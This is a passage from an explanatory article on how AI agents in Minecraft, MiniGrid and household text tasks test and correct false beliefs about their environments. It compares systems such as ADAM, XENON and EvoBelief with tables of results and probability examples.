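- The cautious policy is safe in all of these environments.
- The model's error margins continue to contain the truth as it learns.
- The environment changes smoothly from one state to the next, and the designers know a limit on how fast.

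The agent must also be able to start again after each episode. Because the budget applies to expected cost, the guarantee limits average harm but does not rule out an accident in a particular run. In practice, SOOPER estimates its uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their experiments, but the estimates are not guaranteed to meet the third assumption.

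If the simulator assumes a dry track and the real track is icy, the proof no longer applies, and the first sign of the error may be a crash. Designers can guard against this by making the model cover a wider range of conditions. But the cautious policy then has to be safe in all of them, and if the range is too wide, there may be no such policy.

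## How can an agent test and correct what it has been told?

Exploration protects an agent from false knowledge only if the agent changes its beliefs when the results contradict them. GPT-4's mistakes in Mars, the altered survival game, showed that language models don't always do this. Three recent agents therefore keep their knowledge of the environment outside the language model, as a list of recipes or rules. The model can suggest entries, but ordinary code compares them with what happened and keeps or removes them.

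### Removing one item at a time

Yu and Lu (2024), in *Adam*, describe a Minecraft agent that starts without knowing what its actions do. They replaced the names of the actions with letters, so the agent can't guess that "gatherWoodLog" produces wood. ADAM learns each action in four steps:

1. It starts a new game with every item it has seen so far, performs the action, and records which items it gained and lost. It repeats this several times.
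2. A language model reads the records and guesses which items the action requires.
3. ADAM starts a game with only those items. If the action never works, something is missing, and the model guesses again.
4. ADAM removes one item at a time. If the action works even once without an item, ADAM drops that item from the list. If the action fails every time, the item stays.

Suppose the model outputs a list of likely requirements for making planks: a log and a crafting table. The agent gets no planks without the log but still gets them without the table, so only the log stays on the list. Removing items can only shorten the list, so ADAM must first check that nothing is missing.

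Yu and Lu then changed the game's recipes and compared ADAM with several other agents, including Voyager, which relies on a language model's knowledge of Minecraft. Each agent had three trials of up to 200 steps, where a step is a whole action such as gathering wood. The table shows the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Goal | Voyager, normal recipes | Voyager, altered recipes | ADAM, normal recipes | ADAM, altered recipes |
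|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 | 95 | 23 | 28 |
| Stone tool | 10 | 152 | 33 | 52 |
| Iron tool | 27 | Never | 53 | 94 |
| Diamond | 113 | Never | 68 | 109 |

Voyager made a wooden tool in about a third of the steps ADAM needed when the recipes were normal, but it took more than three times as many steps as ADAM when they were altered. Only ADAM got diamonds in the altered game, succeeding in two of its three trials, and it obtained raw iron 4.6 times faster than the best competing agent.

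Some of Voyager's delay could come from false feedback rather than false beliefs. It reads error messages that list missing ingredients, and Yu and Lu note that these messages may not have matched the altered recipes. The diamond results are also weak evidence about searching, because ADAM's tools, like Voyager's, can locate ore behind rock.

The removal tests helped. For actions that collect materials, ADAM with GPT-4 Turbo always learned what an action required, taking 3.5 steps on average. Without the tests, it succeeded 77 per cent of the time and needed 15.4 steps.

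These tests take little effort because ADAM can restart the game with any items it has already seen. An ordinary player testing whether an iron pickaxe requires a crafting table would have to gather new iron each time a test used it up.

### Finding out which belief is wrong

A failed attempt doesn't show what went wrong. An agent that can't make charcoal may lack an ingredient, or it may be trying to craft charcoal when it should smelt it. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents XENON, an agent that distinguishes these two errors even though it learns only whether each attempt succeeded.

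XENON starts with recipes from a small, 7-billion-parameter language model. The recipes had the right ingredients for only 23 per cent of items, and the right quantities as well for only 8 per cent. Some included items that don't exist in Minecraft.

For each item, XENON counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded and failed. Once an action has failed at least two more times than it has succeeded, XENON removes it from the options it shows the model. After removing all three actions, it treats the ingredients as wrong.

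XENON then borrows ingredients from the three obtained items with the most similar names and raises the quantities after each further revision. If several revisions fail, it treats the item as one that may not exist and removes it from the recipes of other items.

When XENON obtains an item, it replaces the recipe with what it actually used. This correction needs only one success, but it can add unnecessary requirements. For mined items, XENON lists the best pickaxe it was carrying as a requirement. If it first mined coal while carrying an iron pickaxe, it would record that coal requires one, although a wooden pickaxe is enough. ADAM's removal test would catch this error.

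Lee and colleagues also tested a version of ADAM that started each game with nothing and had to gather eight of every known resource before trying something new. In one version of Minecraft, the program that carried out the agents' plans never collected more than seven pieces of gold in a game. This ADAM learned the correct requirements for only about 10 per cent of 67 items there, while XENON learned about 60 per cent. The adaptation also changed other parts of ADAM, but the result shows how much a method can depend on being free to choose its starting items.

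### Can a model correct itself when prompted?

A simpler approach is to show the language model its failed attempt and ask it to correct its belief. Lee and colleagues compared this with XENON's method in a text version of Minecraft, where the right action always works immediately if the agent has the right items. They changed the ingredients of some items, the actions needed to obtain them, or both. The table shows the share of the 67 items for which each agent had the correct requirements after 3,000 steps.

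| How it corrects ingredients | How it corrects actions | Normal rules | Altered ingredients | Altered actions | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's method | XENON's method | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| XENON's method | Prompting | 93% | 93% | 12% | 12% |
| XENON's method | No correction | 84% | 84% | 12% | 12% |
| Prompting | XENON's method | 57% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
| No correction | XENON's method | 53% | 13% | 53% | 13% |

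Prompting helped the model choose actions under the normal rules, but not when the actions had changed. With altered ingredients, it raised the share from 13 to 30 per cent, still far below XENON's 97 per cent.

The model often repeated its mistakes. For example, it predicted that charcoal takes eight logs and that the agent should craft it. After receiving feedback that this had failed, it predicted the same ingredients and action again.

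This evidence comes from a small model in a long task. In a simpler cooking game, the same model succeeded 75 per cent of the time with prompted self-correction, compared with 9 per cent without correction and 100 per cent with XENON's method. Much stronger models can also do better, as GPT-6 Astra did when it ran its own experiments on altered physical laws.

The small model's knowledge was still useful when XENON controlled its use. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the agents the correct ingredients and let them choose among 3 to 45 possible actions. The model never reached the goal alone or with prompted self-correction. When XENON removed the actions that had repeatedly failed, the model always succeeded, taking about 50 steps regardless of the number of actions. Random choice with the same record of failures worked well with few actions but often ran out of time with many.

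XENON also coped with outdated information. When Lee and colleagues gave every agent the correct recipes for the normal game and then changed the rules, XENON obtained far more of the 67 items than the others. In another test, they changed the rules for seven items halfway through, and XENON relearned all seven. However, they told the agents which items had changed, so this test did not measure whether the agents could notice the change themselves.

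An agent with correct recipes still had to search for ore. In most of their tests with the visual game, Lee and colleagues made ore appear near the agent as it dug. In the standard game, where ore is rare, even an agent with perfect plans never obtained a diamond.

### Deciding when to trust a rule

XENON trusts a recipe after one success. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, require more evidence, and their agent also has to notice changes without being told. It writes each belief in a form it can check: if a certain condition holds and the agent takes a certain action, a certain result follows. A belief then goes through four stages:

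1. The agent predicts the result of an action. If the prediction is wrong, or if the agent lacks information that would change its next decision, it proposes one or more explanations.
2. It tests them, either by watching what happens during later tasks or by running an experiment. Before an experiment, it fixes which results would count for and against each explanation.
3. It starts using a rule only after the rule has held in at least two episodes and with at least two different objects or sets of objects. The event that first suggested the rule is not enough.
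4. If a result contradicts the rule, the agent narrows it to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, it stops using the rule but keeps the record, so that later evidence can restore it. It retires the rule when repeated contradictions leave no support at all.

Like the knowledge gradient method, the agent runs an experiment only if at least two plausible results would lead it to act differently.

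Requiring different objects also guards against overbroad rules, such as the bans on gem combinations in Learn2Play Bench.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) choose rules differently in *WALL-E 2.0*. A language model predicts whether each action will succeed and writes rules based on what actually happened. The program then looks for a small set of rules that corrects as many of the model's past mistakes as possible. It repeatedly adds the rule that corrects the most remaining mistakes and stops when no other rule would correct another mistake.

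This keeps the list short, but a rule can fit past mistakes by coincidence. The count also ignores correct predictions that a rule would make wrong. If the model had often wrongly expected crafting to succeed, a rule that crafting always fails would score well by this count alone. EvoBelief requires later evidence, which would contradict such a rule the next time crafting worked.

### When the working key changes

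Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the room behind it. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works. The blue one works in the first 20 episodes and the green one in the next 20, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

The test has three versions. In the control version, only the choice of key is surprising. In the second, the box can be lifted only when the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty, so the agent has to walk through the door, close it and drop the key. In the third, the key unlocks the door without opening it, so the agent has to operate the door again with empty hands.

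The table shows the share of episodes each agent solved before and after the change. All agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. One relied only on the model's prior, and another, WorldEvolver, updated its stored knowledge after wrong predictions.

| Version | Prior only | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48%, then 50% | 20%, then 27% | 83%, then 78% |
| Shut door, empty hands | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 62%, then 95% |
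| Door opens in two stages | 2%, then 0% | 7%, then 17% | 78%, then 82% |

The change did not hurt the agent with only its prior, because that agent had never learned which key worked. EvoBelief improved sharply in the second version, even though what it knew about the key was no longer true. By then it had probably learned how to lift the box, and the rule for lifting it had not changed.

Wang and colleagues used the levels in the second and third versions while developing EvoBelief, so those figures may overstate its performance. On new levels of the same kinds, EvoBelief solved 63 per cent of episodes before the change and 76 per cent after it. The agent with only its prior solved 2.5 per cent before the change and none after it.

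One series of episodes shows how an agent can replace a rule. In episode 5, an experiment led the agent to adopt the rule that the blue key opens the door. The agent dropped this rule within three decisions because it didn't account for whether the door was locked. In episode 6, the agent adopted a more precise version, which worked until episode 20.

After the change, that rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the agent set aside the old evidence for it. Further experiments helped it solve the task again in episode 24. In episode 26, it confirmed that the green key now worked.

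### What the experiments contributed

Across the two harder versions, EvoBelief without experiments solved 0.8 per cent of episodes before the change and none after it, while the full agent solved 70 and 88 per cent. An agent that follows its prior keeps trying the red key or lifting the box with the door open, so, as with a false warning, it rarely produces the evidence that would support a better rule.

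In another variant, the agent ran experiments and confirmed rules but never acted on them. It still solved 57 per cent of episodes, compared with 70 per cent for the full agent on the same levels. So most of the gain came from the experiments, which often also advanced the task. In one episode, the agent made 12 of its 14 decisions as part of experiments. During these, it went through the door with the working key and then closed the door, so it only had to drop the key and lift the box.

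Requiring repeated confirmation made little difference. The agent solved 70 per cent of episodes with the requirement and 68 per cent when it could use a rule after the first supporting observation. This is unsurprising in a game where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, but the experiment therefore provides no evidence that waiting for confirmation is worthwhile.

In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, EvoBelief got enough evidence from ordinary tasks, so it ran no experiments. For example, it learned that it could cool an object only while holding it in front of an open fridge. It used this rule to cool a mug, while an agent that relied only on its prior tried from across the kitchen and never recovered. EvoBelief solved 66 per cent of the tasks, and the other agent solved 43 per cent.

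This suggests that an agent can correct itself as it works if its prior is good enough for it to keep making progress on the task, but has to experiment deliberately if its prior keeps getting it stuck at the same point.

### What testing requires

The three agents rely on different conditions:

| | ADAM | XENON | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a test | A new action | Repeated failure | A wrong prediction or an unknown that affects a decision |
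| What confirms a belief | The action always fails without the item | One success | Success in different episodes and with different objects |
| What it depends on most | Restarts with chosen items | Many attempts at the same item | Visible results and spare steps for experiments |

All three have to see whether an action worked. They would have trouble in a task like GemForge, where the score doesn't show how much better the agent could do.

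Testing can take a large share of the agent's time. XENON rules out every action for an item before it questions the ingredients, so it needed about 1,400 steps to learn the recipes when there were 3 possible actions and about 10,000 when there were 45. In another test of EvoBelief, the agent had to discover a formula for tuning a reactor and could use up to 208 of its 320 actions for experiments. It completed 83 per cent of the normal tasks and 58 per cent of the harder ones, while three other agents completed none.

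In MiniGrid, EvoBelief used only about four steps per episode for experiments. It experimented mostly at the start and again after the key had changed, rather than reserving a fixed share of its time, like the λ of the previous section.

Noisy feedback makes all these tests less reliable. Suppose the right action works only 60 per cent of the time. The chance that it fails on its first two tries is 0.4², or 16 per cent. If it did, XENON would rule it out and, after the wrong actions had failed too, discard a correct recipe. Allowing four failures instead of two lowers the chance of ruling out the right action to 2.6 per cent, but doubles the number of attempts needed to reject an action that never works.

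ADAM has the same problem in its removal tests. It will keep an unnecessary item on the list if every trial without that item happens to fail. With five trials, the chance of this is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent.

Noise also makes it harder to tell when a rule has become outdated. Suppose a key opens a door 90 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent of the time if the lock has changed, and the agent initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a change. After two failures in a row, the probability of a change is

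(0.01 × 0.9²) / (0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.1²) = 0.45

After a third failure, it is 0.88. Two failures were a good reason to drop the rule in MiniGrid, where a correct rule never fails, but here the agent should try once more. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest replacing fixed counts with statistical tests in environments with random effects.

Some tests can't be repeated. ADAM loses nothing when a test goes wrong, because it can start a new game, and a mistake in MiniGrid wastes at most the rest of a 24-step episode. A robot or a program that changes real files may be unable to undo a mistake. For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose explicit risk limits or human approval, but they tested their agent only in simulations.

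### Asking an expert

An agent can also ask someone who knows the answer, which may be safer than testing a dangerous belief. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) tried this with a Minecraft agent and ten people who had played the game. The agent counts a subtask as failed when time runs out. It first tries to correct itself, then asks for help after more than three failures in a row.

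The experts could supply both rules and strategies. An agent trying to mine stone by hand needs the rule that stone requires a pickaxe, while an agent that has a pickaxe but wanders around on the surface needs the advice to dig down.

On the hardest tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent succeeded 10 per cent of the time on its own. When experts read a log of its actions and the agent used their advice directly, it succeeded 68 per cent of the time. When a language model trained to question the expert turned the answers into a plan, the agent succeeded 82 per cent of the time. The model also cut the expert's time from 310 to 79 seconds per task.

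The researchers trained this model on general question answering, with no Minecraft data, so its advantage probably came from asking better questions and making more usable plans rather than knowing more about the game.

On the stone pickaxe task, the agent succeeded far less often when it had to fail more times before it could ask the expert. The researchers think that waiting made it more likely to get into a situation from which it couldn't recover. But the expert was involved for nearly 30 per cent of the task when the agent could ask after one failure, compared with about 10 per cent when it had to fail three times.

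The experiment did not test what happens when the expert is wrong. Expert advice is also supplied knowledge, and people who know normal Minecraft could give false advice about an altered version, just as a language model would. The agent would still have to check their answers against what happens in the game.

The agent also asks for help only when it is visibly failing, so it would not get help correcting a false belief that still lets it complete its task, such as outdated advice about where to dig for diamonds.
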